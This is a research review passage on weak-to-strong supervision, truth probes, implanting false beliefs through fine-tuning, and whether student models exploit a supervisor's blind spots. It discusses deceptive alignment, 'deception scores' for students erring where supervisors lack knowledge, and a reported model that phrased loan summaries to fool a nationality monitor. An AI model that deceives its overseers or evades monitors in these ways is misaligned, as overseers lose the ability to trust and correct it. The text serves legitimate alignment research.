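The team also fine-tuned language models on labels with different patterns of mistakes. When they flipped the labels of the longest questions, students learned these mistakes much faster than a weak model's natural ones. In the most extreme test, they added the supervisor's answer to each prompt, as in "I think this is correct. What do you think?" Students then recovered only 0.2% of the gap on average, compared with about 20% on the original tasks. Training them partly on their own answers raised this to only 4.6%, compared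 with about 80% on the original tasks.

The added sentence appears in every training prompt and is a cue to the supervisor's answer, not its identity. Unlike Alice's prompts, none of these prompts reward the student for answering correctly when the supervisor is wrong.

For a student that combines its training labels linearly, the effect of mistakes can be written out. If *t* stands for the correct labels, *e* for the supervisor's errors and *S* for the student's way of learning, its predictions are

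*S*(*t* + *e*) = *St* + *Se*.

The student's learning method filters out some of the supervisor's errors, leaving in *Se* only those it can represent. Li and Cai (2026) proved in *Accuracy Is Not Value* that a supervisor's value to such a student depends on the errors that remain, and that unlabeled data can't reveal this value. Determining it requires some correct labels, though possibly few. *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) similarly traces the errors a student inherits to an overlap between its representations and the supervisor's.

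Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that across 12 pairs of language models, students gained more from weak labels on tasks where their predictions differed more from the supervisor's. They also found that the mistakes of more capable models are becoming more alike, which could reduce these gains.

Burns and colleagues warn that future models may imitate human supervisors more readily than their students imitated small models. Pretraining on human text teaches a model to predict what people think and say, so it may easily learn to simulate a human supervisor. The students in their experiments had no comparable practice at predicting a weak model. Larger students copied mistakes at a lower rate, but this trend may therefore not continue when the supervisor is a person.

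### Biased data and mistaken labels

Burns and colleagues relate their probe result to work on image classifiers that learned from biased data. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, studied classifiers that distinguish waterbirds from landbirds. In 95% of the training images, the background matched the bird, so a model could do well by checking for water. The classifier was 74.9% accurate on the combination of bird and background it handled worst. Retraining just the last layer on a balanced set of images raised this to 92.9%. The earlier layers had evidently learned to recognize the birds, but the last layer gave too much weight to the background.

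Networks pretrained on other images could still recognize birds after training only on images with matching backgrounds. Their accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background was 38.4%, but it rose to 94% when the experimenters showed the birds on plain gray. In a harder test, Kirichenko and colleagues placed a simple digit above a more complex picture, such as a coat or a dress. When the digit perfectly predicted the label, the network got 0% on the worst mismatched group, but a linear classifier could still identify the coat or dress accurately from the network's features. When the complex picture was a car or a truck, the linear classifier worked well only if the digit sometimes failed to match the label.

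All the labels in these experiments were correct. Of the 4,795 bird images in the standard training set, 240 had a mismatched background, and training on them rewarded the network for recognizing the bird. A supervisor who judged by background would mislabel exactly those 240, and training on those labels would penalize the network for classifying the images correctly. The experiments show that a network can rely on a shortcut without losing the better feature, but they don't show that it would keep that feature if training penalized its use.

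Last-layer retraining also needs correct labels for cases where the shortcut fails. Even with those labels, it may not remove the bias completely. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tried it on medical data and found that it could help the worst-served groups but left the models susceptible to misleading correlations.

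*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) studies a case closer to a mistaken supervisor. A weak teacher learns from data with a misleading correlation, then labels new data for a stronger student. The paper proves, for a regression model, that a student with enough labels surpasses the teacher if exceptions to the correlation are equally common in both datasets. If they aren't, the student may fail to improve however many labels it gets. Retraining the student on the examples where it was most confident helped in those cases. Liu and colleagues measured the student's performance, so their results don't show whether a student that failed had lost the better feature or merely ignored it.

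### Describing the evaluator in the prompt

If a cue helps a model keep the truth apart from a supervisor's mistakes, developers could supply one deliberately. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* tests this by describing the evaluator in each training prompt. In its arithmetic experiment, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct sees a one-digit addition with a user's answer and judges whether the answer is correct. The reward depends on the evaluator's suggestibility, *s*:

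| User's answer | Reward for "correct" | Reward for "incorrect" |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 or *s*, whichever is larger | 0 |
| Wrong | *s* | 1 |

During training, *s* ranged from 0.5 to 1.5, so agreeing with a wrong answer brought a higher reward than rejecting it when *s* was above 1, and a lower one when *s* was below 1. If the values were spread evenly, *s* averaged 1, and a model that couldn't see the evaluator's description would receive the same average reward on wrong answers whether it agreed with them or rejected them.

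Models trained without descriptions agreed with 47.9% of wrong answers, almost the same as the untrained model's 47.4%. With descriptions in training and a stricter evaluator (*s* = 0) in the test prompt than any seen in training, that rate fell to 21.6%, and accuracy rose from 51.5% to 73.8%.

Of the nine runs in the average, six learned to follow the description and three stayed close to the original behavior. If those three had remained at 47.4%, the other six would have averaged about 9%. A control with shuffled descriptions, which no longer matched the rewards, gave 47.6%, so the improvement depended on the descriptions matching the rewards, not on the extra text.

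This supports the idea that a cue matters, but it also makes the experiment more like training a quirky model than ordinary training. Evaluators with *s* below 1 rewarded the truth, much as Alice's labels do, so the model had learned from honest feedback on the same task. It then had to extend that behavior to an even stricter evaluator.

The other experiment had no evaluator in Alice's role. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct learned from political texts written from progressive or conservative viewpoints, each with a matching description. When the test prompt asked for an unbiased text, an AI grader rated 64.8% of the results even-handed, compared with 49.8% after training without descriptions. The original model scored 82.0%, so the descriptions preserved only some of its earlier behavior.

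Neither experiment examined activations. In the arithmetic task, the model might work out every sum and then decide whether to agree, or it might check the sum only when the description calls for a strict judgment. Either process would produce the same outputs. Researchers could distinguish the two by training a probe on prompts with strict evaluators and testing it on wrong answers in prompts with suggestible evaluators, provided they also checked that the probe wasn't just tracking the model's output.

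Even if a probe could still recover the truth from the model, the model wouldn't need to represent what a suggestible evaluator believes. The description specifies only that agreement is rewarded, and the prompt already contains the answer to agree with.

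## How training on false answers changes what the model holds true

Student models trained on weak labels saw mostly correct answers, so the truth was still useful for predicting the labels. It is no longer useful in that way when a model is trained only on false answers, and without a persona cue the model can't link the falsehoods to a particular person. The model might keep the truth internally but stop reporting it, or the falsehood might replace the truth. Researchers have tested this with models trained on wrong answers across a whole subject and with models trained on a single false fact.

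### Five levels of wrongness

Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers to questions about arithmetic, trivia, cooking and the rules of sports. To get these answers, they instructed a model to answer incorrectly and then rewrite each answer three times, making it more wrong each time. A second model rated the results from 1 to 10, and the team sorted them into five levels. They deleted the instructions before training, so the data contained only ordinary questions with confident false answers.

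These examples come from a smaller model that they also tested:

| Level | Where to see the Eiffel Tower | A word problem whose answer is 108 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Madrid | 110 |
| 3 | London | 324 |
| 5 | Floating in the Gulf of Mexico | 240 |

The ratings are rough, since Madrid is no better an answer than London. In arithmetic, they depend on both the reasoning and the result, so 240 can rank as more wrong than 324.

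The team tested the trained models on new questions from the same domains. They let each model answer freely and also gave it a multiple-choice version with the correct answer and one wrong answer from each level. For the multiple-choice version, they recorded the probability the model assigned to each option's letter, averaged over different orderings of the options. They also measured how well a linear truth probe separated the correct answers from the wrong ones.

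Before training, the multiple-choice probabilities and the probe both separated true from false answers more clearly when the false answers were more wrong. After training, the models' free answers were about as wrong as their training data, but their multiple-choice probabilities still favored the correct answer. The probe now separated the truth from the kind of false answers used in training less clearly when those answers were more wrong. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues call this disagreement between the measures "internal inconsistency", and it grew as the training answers became more wrong.

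The measures may disagree because each one depends on something besides the truth. The training changed the models' free answers directly. Multiple-choice questions have a different form, and the models were not trained to choose wrong letters, so the habit of answering wrongly may not have carried over. The result still shows that the models could use what they knew to pick the correct answer. But that answer was among the options, and recognizing it may be easier than producing it.

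The probe's decline could mean that the truth was fading from the activations, or that the probe partly tracked which answer the model would give. In the earlier toy model, a probe that takes a share *a* of its score from the truth and the rest from the model's output gives a true statement a score of 2*a* − 1 when the output is wrong. If training strengthens the output's signal so that *a* falls from 0.8 to 0.55, that score falls from 0.6 to 0.1, even though the activations still represent the truth as strongly as before. Fitting a new probe with correct labels on each trained model would help distinguish the two explanations, as it did for Bob's prompts.

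### Why surviving beliefs might matter

The study was mainly about misalignment, which here means that a model gives harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to its training. Earlier work had found that training a model on harmful advice in one area can cause this, an effect called emergent misalignment. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues suspected that harmless falsehoods could cause it too if the model still disbelieved them.

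In mathematics, the share of misaligned answers rose from 4% after training on the mildest errors to more than 60% after training on the worst. The less the model believed the training answers beforehand, the more misaligned it became. In every domain, the strength of this correlation was above 0.8 on one set of test questions and above 0.7 on another, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Absurdity could also explain the trend, because the answers the model believed least were also the most absurd. Damage to the model's general abilities doesn't seem to explain it, since scores on a broad knowledge test fell only slightly and didn't follow how wrong the training answers were.

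To study belief more directly, the team then changed one fact at a time. They started with 20 candidates and kept the 12 that a truth probe showed the original model clearly believed. The other eight were events after the model's training data ended, so it had no true belief to overturn. One of the 12 was the result of the Brexit referendum. The false training answers assumed that Remain had won by 52% to 48%. The questions didn't assume either outcome, and some, such as a request to plan a weekend in Paris from London, related to it only indirectly.

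After training, every model asserted its false fact when asked new questions. To see what remained of the true one, the team calculated

surviving belief = (average score of true statements − average score of false statements) / spread of scores on unrelated prompts,

where the scores come from a truth probe and the spread is their standard deviation. For example, if the true statements average 1.2, the false ones −0.6 and the spread is 0.9, surviving belief is 2. A negative value means that the probe now rates the false version as more true.

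Across the facts, surviving belief correlated at 0.96 with misaligned answers on the first set of questions and at 0.77 with concerning answers on the AISI set. Pluto was the one exception, with more misalignment than its surviving belief predicted, and the 0.96 appears to exclude it. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues infer that a model becomes misaligned when it asserts something it still represents as false.

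This doesn't fit easily with the probe results for the five levels of wrongness. Across those levels, misalignment was highest where the probe separated true from false answers least, but with single facts it was highest where the probe separated them most. The researchers reconcile the two experiments through the multiple-choice results, which show a preference for the truth at every level. But the probe can't be a simple measure of harmful disbelief in both experiments. Training on thousands of wrong answers may change how a whole domain is represented, while training on one fact leaves the rest of the model's knowledge as a stable point of comparison.

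### The same falsehood told in two ways

With only 12 facts, the correlation could reflect other differences between the facts, such as how familiar they are. The team therefore compared two ways of teaching the same false fact. For the "instructed-false" data, they told a model to base its answers on the false claim and never acknowledge that it was false. For the "immersive-false" data, they described a world where the claim was true and what followed from it, and told the model that it knew the claim was true.

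Most models trained on the immersive answers had a negative surviving belief, meaning the false fact now scored higher than the true one on the probe. They were also less misaligned than the models trained on the instructed answers for all 12 facts on the first set of questions, and for 11 on the AISI questions, where the two versions of a fact about mitochondria tied. The difference was largest for Pluto, mitochondria and the largest ocean, and almost zero for several political facts and a Nobel Prize.

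The team deleted both sets of instructions before training and filtered out answers that hinted at the truth, so the difference must have come from the remaining questions and answers. A simple classifier based on word counts told the two kinds of answers apart 89% of the time, but only 60% of the time on a fact left out of its training, so most of the wording it relied on was specific to each fact. The immersive answers may have drawn more often on consequences that fit together, which would give the model a consistent alternative to learn instead of an isolated false claim.

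Surviving belief doesn't explain the whole difference in misalignment. Even at the same level of surviving belief, models trained on immersive answers were less misaligned, and the correlation between surviving belief and misalignment was weaker among them, at 0.80 excluding Pluto. The comparison is still better evidence than the correlation across facts, because it holds the fact constant.

### Facts implanted through documents

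Synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) is a more thorough way to build a consistent alternative. It trains a model on invented articles, textbook passages and other documents that treat a false fact as true. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used SDF to implant 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. For each fact, they trained the model on 40,000 such documents mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages. Some facts were obviously false, such as gravity weakening with the cube of distance. Others were subtle technical errors or false versions of recent events.

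Researchers tested how deeply a model held each false fact by checking whether it used the fact in related tasks, defended it when challenged and represented it internally as it represents genuine knowledge. They compared training on documents with persuasive system prompts and with a method that edits the model's weights directly. The edited models did poorly on all three tests. Prompted models used the false facts in related tasks but often abandoned them when challenged. Models trained on documents mostly kept the false facts, even when told that their recent fine-tuning had taught them something false and that they should answer from common sense.

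Training instilled the obviously false facts less firmly. After training on the false law of gravity, the model applied it to physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticize a text that contained it. The models in *Knowingly Wrong* also gave different answers depending on the type of question, free text or multiple choice.

A model can also retain an original fact without treating it as true. Slocum and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B to believe that cakes bake at 450°F instead of the correct 350°F. Its reasoning about the question included 350°F as common advice, but the model treated that as a mistake and settled on 450°F.

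A model's behavior can't fully show what it believes. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that checking an implanted belief takes the same methods as checking any other belief, so these methods can't rule out that the model is playing a role or holds the belief only in some contexts.

### What probes find in implanted facts

Slocum and colleagues trained truth probes on the modified models, using true and false answers to general-knowledge questions. They then applied the probes to statements about the implanted falsehoods. The probes mostly classified the implanted falsehoods as true and the original facts as false, except where the implanted falsehood was among the most obvious.

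These probes were fitted after the fine-tuning, so an outdated probe can't explain the reversal. But the probes may again have tracked the model's preferred answers, which are usually correct on general-knowledge questions and false on the implanted facts. System prompts caused similar reversals, although the model often abandoned the prompted beliefs when challenged. So these reversals don't establish that the model no longer represents the truth.

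In a stricter test, the team implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 facts they hadn't implanted. They then searched for a single direction that separated true from false statements on 59 of these topics and tested it on the remaining one. These "adversarial" probes identified most of the implanted falsehoods, but they missed all the false events dated after the model's original training data ended and three of the five dated before it.

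A probe that can separate implanted falsehoods from true statements may be detecting traces of fine-tuning rather than the model's disbelief. Such traces may also have made the two conditions easier to separate in Zolfaghari's study of synthetic dishonesty. The true facts that Slocum and colleagues implanted help to control for this, because a probe would misclassify them if it labeled everything associated with synthetic documents as false. When they left those facts out, the probe caught more of the false events from before the cutoff.

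Even with the control, other clues remained. The team used a sparse autoencoder to break an adversarial probe into features. Some responded to false claims, but others responded to hypothetical scenarios and to things being normal or expected. The synthetic documents used words for surprise much more often than ordinary web text, so the probe may have partly detected that the false facts came from documents presenting them as surprising.

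### Two readings of a lower probe score

When a truth probe's score falls after fine-tuning, the model may have changed what it holds true. Alternatively, it may still represent the truth in a direction that the probe no longer reads. Suppose true and false statements originally lie *d* standard deviations apart along the probe's direction. Fine-tuning changes this distance to *d*′ and turns the direction by an angle *θ*. If the noise is equal in every direction, the old probe now finds a gap of

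*d*′ cos *θ*.

With an original gap of 3, the probe has an AUROC of 0.98. If the gap shrinks to 1.5 and the direction stays the same, the AUROC falls to 0.86. If the gap stays at 3 but the direction turns by 60 degrees, the AUROC also falls to 0.86, because cos *θ* is 0.5. Fitting a new probe would distinguish these cases, since its AUROC would be 0.86 in the first and 0.98 in the second.

During training, a model can lose some information and also change how it represents what remains. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) followed a model through reinforcement learning on coding tasks, using probes for information in the prompt rather than for truth. The score of a probe fitted before this training fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while the score of probes refitted at each stage fell only to 0.792. Refitting therefore recovered about half of the loss. The other half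 may not all be lost information, because a linear probe can miss information that the network now represents nonlinearly.

A refitted probe may track the model's output instead of the truth. Jayabahu compared 12 pairs of prompts for the game of allies and rivals. The two prompts in each pair made the model deceive at almost the same rate. With probes refitted to each prompt's ally trials, the AUROCs within a pair typically differed by 0.335, compared with 0.025 for a fixed probe. Refitting created differences that the model's behavior gave no reason to expect. A fixed probe can also fail if the model's representation of the truth has moved, so agreement between the two probes is better evidence than either result alone.

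### Refitting the instrument after training

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, made this comparison with a different instrument. They used a Jacobian lens, which translates a middle layer's activations into the words they make the model more likely to produce. After Qwen3-8B had read a fact in its prompt, they counted how many of the top ten words meant something like "false", "wrong" or "mistaken". These are the averages over layers 16 to 28:

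| Model | Fact in the prompt | Words for falsity |
|---|---|---|
| Original | True | 0.007 |
| Original | False | 0.534 |
| Trained on a false fact through documents | The same false fact | 0.006 |
| Trained on a false fact through documents | Other false facts | 0.324 |

The trained models no longer flagged the false fact they had learned, but they still flagged others, so the lens had not simply stopped working. However, the count for other false facts was about 40% lower than in the original model, so training on one falsehood may have weakened the model's response to falsehoods in general.

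Sutradhar and Roger also refitted the lens to each trained model, in case the original had missed a signal that had moved, but the results didn't change. This suggests that training had removed the sign of falsity, at least in a form that the model could easily put into words. The model could still store the correct fact without flagging the false one. The lens also detects only a particular set of words, so it may miss doubts in other forms.

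The study mainly aimed to build a single model that accepts any fact placed inside a special tag in its prompt. The researchers trained it on documents about many different false facts, each with its own fact in the tag. For a set of simple false statements, the trained models' falsity count was between 0.31 and 0.34 when the statements were outside the tag and close to zero when they were inside it. The original model flagged them strongly in both places. After training, whether the same statement registered as false therefore depended on whether it was in the tag.

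### Keeping a probe from before training

Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, instead kept their truth probes fixed. They fitted the probes to unmodified models, using statements about translations, numbers, cities and general facts. They then trained the models on documents about a fictional AI system and its behavior, and applied the same probes to statements about whether various people, companies and objects exist.

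In the unmodified Qwen3-14B, the probe rated real things 30 points more likely to be real than made-up ones. After the model was trained on the documents, the difference fell to 9.7 points, even though the made-up things in this test were unrelated to the documents. Training the model to accept one set of inventions apparently made it worse at recognizing others.

To check whether the probe itself had failed, the team retested it on the plain factual statements. Its AUROC fell only from 1.00 to about 0.98, so the truth direction hadn't moved much for these. But the perfect starting score suggests that the probe was fitted on the same statements, which would make this an easy test. When the statements appeared in a chat format, the AUROC fell from about 0.97 to between 0.87 and 0.90. Part of the 20-point loss could therefore come from the old probe fitting the new model less well.

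After training, the model's own answers also distinguished less clearly between real and made-up things, but the change was in how it classified the made-up ones. When asked whether these were real or fictional, it gave "real" about 60% of the probability, up from 6%. On the probe, made-up things rose only from 45% to 50%, and most of the change came from real things, which fell from 76% to 60%.

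A belief can be implanted without this damage. Nutter and colleagues also trained the same kind of LoRA correction on the base model, before its chat training, and then added it to the chat model. That model accepted the fictional company and its AI system just as readily, but the probe still separated real things from made-up ones by 18.6 points.

### When the truth persists and when it gives way

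The truth seems more likely to persist when the falsehood contradicts well-established knowledge, or when the training data asserts the falsehood without supporting details. The false law of gravity is an example of the first case. The model did not hold it securely, even though the documents described a whole world in which it was true. The instructed-false facts are examples of the second case. When the truth persists, the model may give the false answer to one kind of question and the correct answer to another. A plausible falsehood is more likely to replace the truth, especially when the training data surrounds it with consistent details. The model then tends to defend the falsehood, and the probes often rate it as true.

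The length of training may also matter. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) studied networks that learn an artificial grammar and are then fine-tuned on text that uses only some of its rules. The old behavior disappears quickly, while the underlying representations drift slowly. A model could stop giving the correct answer while still representing it, then lose more of that representation if training continues. The experiments on false facts mostly compared finished models, so they can't show whether a truth the model still represented would have survived further training.

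Fine-tuning can also change a model's answers without changing how it represents truth. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested base models on negated statements. A probe separated the true statements from the false ones perfectly, but the OLMo 2 base model made only weak use of this information in its answers, and the Apertus base model tended to get the statements backward. Fine-tuning corrected both models' answers, and probe accuracy stayed at its ceiling. But this training rewarded correct answers, so it put no pressure on the models to change their representation of truth.

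The supervisor who ranks cities by winter weather falls between these cases. The false labels follow a consistent rule, but no accompanying text describes a world in which Toronto lies north of London, and the labels contradict latitudes that appear in many texts. If the same conditions apply, a student would be more likely to keep correct beliefs about famous cities than about small towns, where it knew less and the supervisor's answer would seem plausible.

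## Whether separate representations explain errors confined to a supervisor's blind spots

A student that answers correctly wherever its supervisor can check, and wrongly only where the supervisor can't, seems to be taking advantage of the supervisor's ignorance. The quirky models suggest how it might do this, because their activations appear to hold both the truth and the mistaken labeler's answer. The argument has three premises:

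1. Quirky models represent both the truth and the labeler's answer.
2. An ordinary student with one fallible supervisor would also represent both.
3. A student that errs only where its supervisor can't check does so by consulting both.

The evidence supports the claim about quirky models, within limits. Truth probes also work on Bob's prompts in the middle layers, and probes for Bob's answers also work on Alice's prompts. But the models were small and learned only two personas, and a probe for Bob's hemisphere answers may detect only longitude.

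### What an ordinary student would hold

The claim about ordinary students has much less support. Some students trained on weak labels held more of the truth in their last layer than their answers reflected. But no experiment has yet tested whether a student that learned a systematic mistake without a persona cue keeps separate records of the truth and the supervisor's answer. As a step in that direction, Mallen and colleagues suggested fine-tuning a model on more natural feedback, such as people's preferences, perhaps with nothing in the prompt to indicate whether a label is reliable. Researchers would then try to catch the outputs that reproduce labeling errors.

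With a single supervisor, a probe in such an experiment can't distinguish the supervisor's answer from the answer the student is trained to give, because the two are the same. Alice's prompts separate them in a quirky model, but for an ordinary student, researchers would need prompts that ask for someone else's answer, such as a geographer's. They would also have to check that these prompts hadn't themselves created the second record.

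### The hemisphere rule

The claim that such a student consults both answers fails even in a simple case. In the published version of the hemisphere rule, which the released labels reverse, Bob calls a city northern if its longitude is positive, meaning that it lies east of Greenwich:

| City | Latitude | Longitude | Correct answer | Bob's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 49° N | 2° E | Northern | Northern |
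| Lima | 12° S | 77° W | Southern | Southern |
| New York | 41° N | 74° W | Northern | Southern |
| Sydney | 34° S | 151° E | Southern | Northern |

A student that has learned only the longitude rule gives Bob's answer for all four cities. It makes the same mistakes as Bob on New York and Sydney because it uses the same shortcut, and it does not represent that he is wrong there.

An argument about climbers helps explain why the premise still seems plausible. *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (Agolli, 2026) discusses the philosopher Maria Lasonen-Aarnio's point that a climber who double-checked equipment only after making a mistake would have to be sensitive to having made it. By the same reasoning, a student that errs only when its supervisor is wrong should be sensitive to the supervisor's mistakes. That would follow if the student normally told the truth and made selective exceptions,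 but the longitude student applies one rule to every city.

### Three students with the same answers

Consider two alternatives to the longitude student. One works out the correct hemisphere, then reverses it for northern cities in the west and southern cities in the east. The other works out the correct hemisphere, estimates whether this supervisor would notice a wrong answer, and gives a wrong answer whenever it would pass. All three students match every one of Bob's labels, but they should respond differently to further tests:

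| Test | Applies the rule | Alters the truth | Checks what the supervisor could detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe for the correct hemisphere | May succeed, if latitude is still readable | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Reversing the truth inside the model, after any decision to err | Answer stays the same | Answer changes | Answer changes |
| Probe for "the supervisor is wrong here" | Could succeed only by accident | Succeeds | Succeeds |
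| Giving the supervisor a map that shows New York's latitude | Still "southern" for New York | Still "southern" | Switches to "northern" |

A truth probe can therefore succeed on all three students. Reversing the truth can identify the longitude student, but telling the other two apart requires changing what the supervisor can detect.

Training on Bob's labels also doesn't reward a student for checking what he could detect. He is confident about every city, so copying him already gets a perfect score, and comparing his answer with the truth can't improve it. The altering student is more plausible for addition, where it can make the same change every time without first determining whether Bob is wrong.

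### Testing for "the supervisor is wrong here"

Let *t* be +1 for a northern city and −1 for a southern one, and let *b* be Bob's answer on the same scale. Bob is wrong when *t* and *b* differ, so the signal for his mistakes is

*w* = −*t*·*b*,

which is +1 for New York and Sydney and −1 for Paris and Lima. Probes that find *t* and *b* don't show that the model has multiplied them, and because *w* is an exclusive-or, no weighted sum of the two answers can reproduce it.

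A researcher therefore has to train a separate probe on labels for *w*, using equal numbers of cities from each of the four combinations. Without that balance the test is too easy, because 15 of Bob's 16 mistakes in the released sample were about northern cities, and a probe that detected only his answer "southern" would catch all 15.

Even a balanced success wouldn't show that the student is exploiting its supervisor. Language models sometimes represent exclusive-ors they have no apparent use for, and the altering student needs this one to choose which cities to reverse.

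### Moving the blind spot

A more informative test would change what the supervisor can detect and check whether the student's errors change too. Suppose we add to the prompt that the supervisor has a map of the Americas with the equator marked. The supervisor would notice a wrong answer about New York but still miss one about Sydney. A student that checks what the supervisor could detect should correct its answer about New York and keep its mistake about Sydney. The other two students should still make both mistakes.

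The researchers must not supply new labels along with the map, because any student could learn a new rule from those labels. They also need a control, such as telling the student that the supervisor has a book of American recipes. If that also changes the student's errors, the student is reacting to the mention of America.

A human simulator would also pass this test. It could predict that someone with the map will call New York northern without comparing that person's answer with the truth. This explanation is realistic because language models can track what a character in a short story has seen. Distinguishing simulation from exploitation requires questions whose answers the supervisor admits to not knowing. A simulator has no wrong answer to copy on those questions, so any errors the student still makes must have another cause.

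### Students with something to gain

Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Super(ficial)-alignment*, gave students such a reason. A weak model taught a stronger one, the student, to prefer the more harmless of two replies, while a second objective rewarded either harmful choices or helpful ones. They then collected the questions the student got wrong only when the second objective was present. Their "deception score" is the share of these questions whose answers the strong model knows and the weak model doesn't. A model counts as knowing an answer if it gives the correct choice a probability of at least 0.75 after training on correct labels.

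In the first set of experiments, the scores were mostly around 0.2 or higher, and some exceeded 0.5. They rose as the gap between the two models widened. Yang and colleagues concluded that stronger students are probably more prone to deceive their supervisors where the supervisors lack knowledge.

In one of their settings, the training objective could produce this pattern by itself. Let *m* be the probability that the weak model gives to the harmless reply, and *M* the student's. Training on the weak labels pulls *M* toward *m* with a force of *m* − *M*. Whenever *M* is below 0.5, the second objective pushes it down with a force of 0.5*M*. The forces balance when

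*M* = *m*/1.5.

If *m* is 0.6, a student that starts below 0.5 settles at 0.4 and stays wrong. If *m* is 0.9, the balance point is 0.6, but the downward push stops at 0.5, so the student continues up to 0.9. The dividing line is *m* = 0.75, the same cutoff that defines what the weak model knows. A student that only fitted each label would therefore get stuck only on questions the weak model doesn't know, even though it never estimates what its supervisor could detect.

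The score would then also rise with the strong model's ability. Suppose the weak model doesn't know the answers to 40% of the questions, and the errors spread evenly over them. If the strong model knows half of these answers, the questions that only it can answer make up 20% of the total, and the deception score is 0.5. If a stronger model knows three-quarters of them, those questions make up 30% of the total, and the score is 0.75. The score rises by 25 percentage points, while the share of questions that only the stronger model can answer rises by 10. Yang and colleagues took a faster rise in the score than in this share as a sign that stronger models are more prone to deceive.

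The calculation doesn't cover all of Yang and colleagues' results. They found similar patterns with other cutoffs, and in experiments where the student saw only which reply the weak model preferred. But weak labels are generally least reliable where the weak model is unsure, so a competing objective should meet the least resistance there too. Yang and colleagues acknowledge a similar ambiguity even without a second objective, because they can't fully separate active deception from the effect of more wrong labels on questions the student knows.

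### One mechanism for every question

A student's errors can be confined to a supervisor's blind spot even when the supervisor never makes a mistake. Suppose the supervisor labels cities by whether they are in the Northern Hemisphere, but labels only German and Argentine cities, all correctly. The German cities are all in the Northern and Eastern Hemispheres, and the Argentine cities are all in the Southern and Western, so a student that goes by longitude gets a perfect score. That student then gets New York and Sydney wrong, and the supervisor can't check either one. It makes these errors by using longitude, not the truth or anyone's mistaken answer.

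Mallen and colleagues describe this kind of case as a limitation of their experiments. Their tests represent a model that is truthful on questions people can check and may switch to another mechanism on the rest. They point out that a model could instead always use one mechanism that doesn't track the truth but gives false answers only on questions nobody can check. Their example is deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well under supervision in order to pursue other goals later. The example of the longitude student shows that an innocent shortcut can have the same structure.

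Probes trained on checkable questions are less reassuring in this situation. A truth probe fitted to German and Argentine cities could learn longitude rather than truth and still score perfectly. An anomaly detector might not flag New York, because the student processes it the same way as Buenos Aires.

### Lying, role-play and reflex

Evidence that a student knows the right answer still wouldn't show that it is deceiving anyone. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, a paper from Google DeepMind, distinguishes reflexes that happen to mislead from acts that aim to change someone's beliefs. An opossum plays dead when it feels threatened, whereas a poker player bluffs to change what an opponent believes. The paper groups the opossum with a model fine-tuned to answer wrongly whenever the user's name is Alice. A quirky model that errs for Bob is almost the same case.

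They recommend changing the circumstances, in particular what the model or its target believes, and watching how the behavior responds. To test whether a dog whines at the door only to be let out to play, for example, one can see whether it gives up when its owner is clearly skeptical. Moving a supervisor's blind spot applies the same idea. Without such a test, even elaborate behavior is ambiguous. One model learned to favor certain nationalities when summarizing loan applications, while a monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The model described the disfavored applicants more critically, which fooled the monitor. It might have planned this, or just learned to describe some nationalities harshly.

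Role-play is another complication. When a prompt cast Gemini 2.5 Pro as a guard who had reason to lie to the president, its reply included stage directions, which suggests it treated the scene as fiction. A prompt can also change what a model believes. When Gemini was told it was Qwen, a different AI model, it was very hard to convince otherwise, so its false statements about itself may have been sincere.

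Probes don't easily distinguish lying from role-play, because in both cases a model can defend a statement that its activations still represent as mostly false. Sturgeon and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 70B a more thorough form of character training, after which it defended its persona's false beliefs 62% of the time when challenged. On the truth probe, those beliefs had moved only 12% of the way from "false" to "true".

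Ignorance can also look like lying. A student that no longer knows New York's latitude and one that still knows it may both write "New York is in the Southern Hemisphere". In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) studied similar pairs, in which a model wrote "I do not know the answer" both when it knew the answer and when it didn't. On Llama 3.3 70B, directions derived from deceptive and honest personas separated the two cases no better than random directions. A direction built from questions the model could answer and questions nobody could answer did separate them. It also worked on a second model and narrowly on a third, but failed on a fourth.

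A behavioral test can show whether a model still relies on something it denies. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) trained models to assume that the user was a woman, or a man, while denying any knowledge of the user's gender. The models were then asked for translations into languages whose grammar depends on that gender. On new questions of this kind, models trained from the two base models made the intended assumption in 60% and 78% of cases. For the hemisphere student, researchers could ask which months are summer in an unfamiliar town. If the student calls the town southern but places its summer in July, it is still using the correct hemisphere to answer the question about summer.

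Agolli distinguishes between information that an outsider could recover from a system, information the system uses in reaching its conclusions, and information available to it when it assesses those conclusions. Truth probes mainly establish that quirky models contain the correct answer. Such a result on the seasons test would show that a student uses that answer in reaching its conclusions. Neither would show that the student can tell its supervisor is wrong, or that it answers as it does for that reason.

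### The case for a link to deception

The quirky results may bear on deception even if separate representations don't explain the errors. A model can't knowingly lie about a city's hemisphere without representing the right answer in some form, and the quirky models show that training on false answers can leave a representation of the right answer that a simple probe can find. The Google DeepMind researchers note that a detector of known falsehoods should catch strategic lies, along with much that isn't strategic. The motive may not matter for safety. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) counts any statement that contradicts a model's default beliefs as a lie, even in role-play, because users receive the same misinformation.

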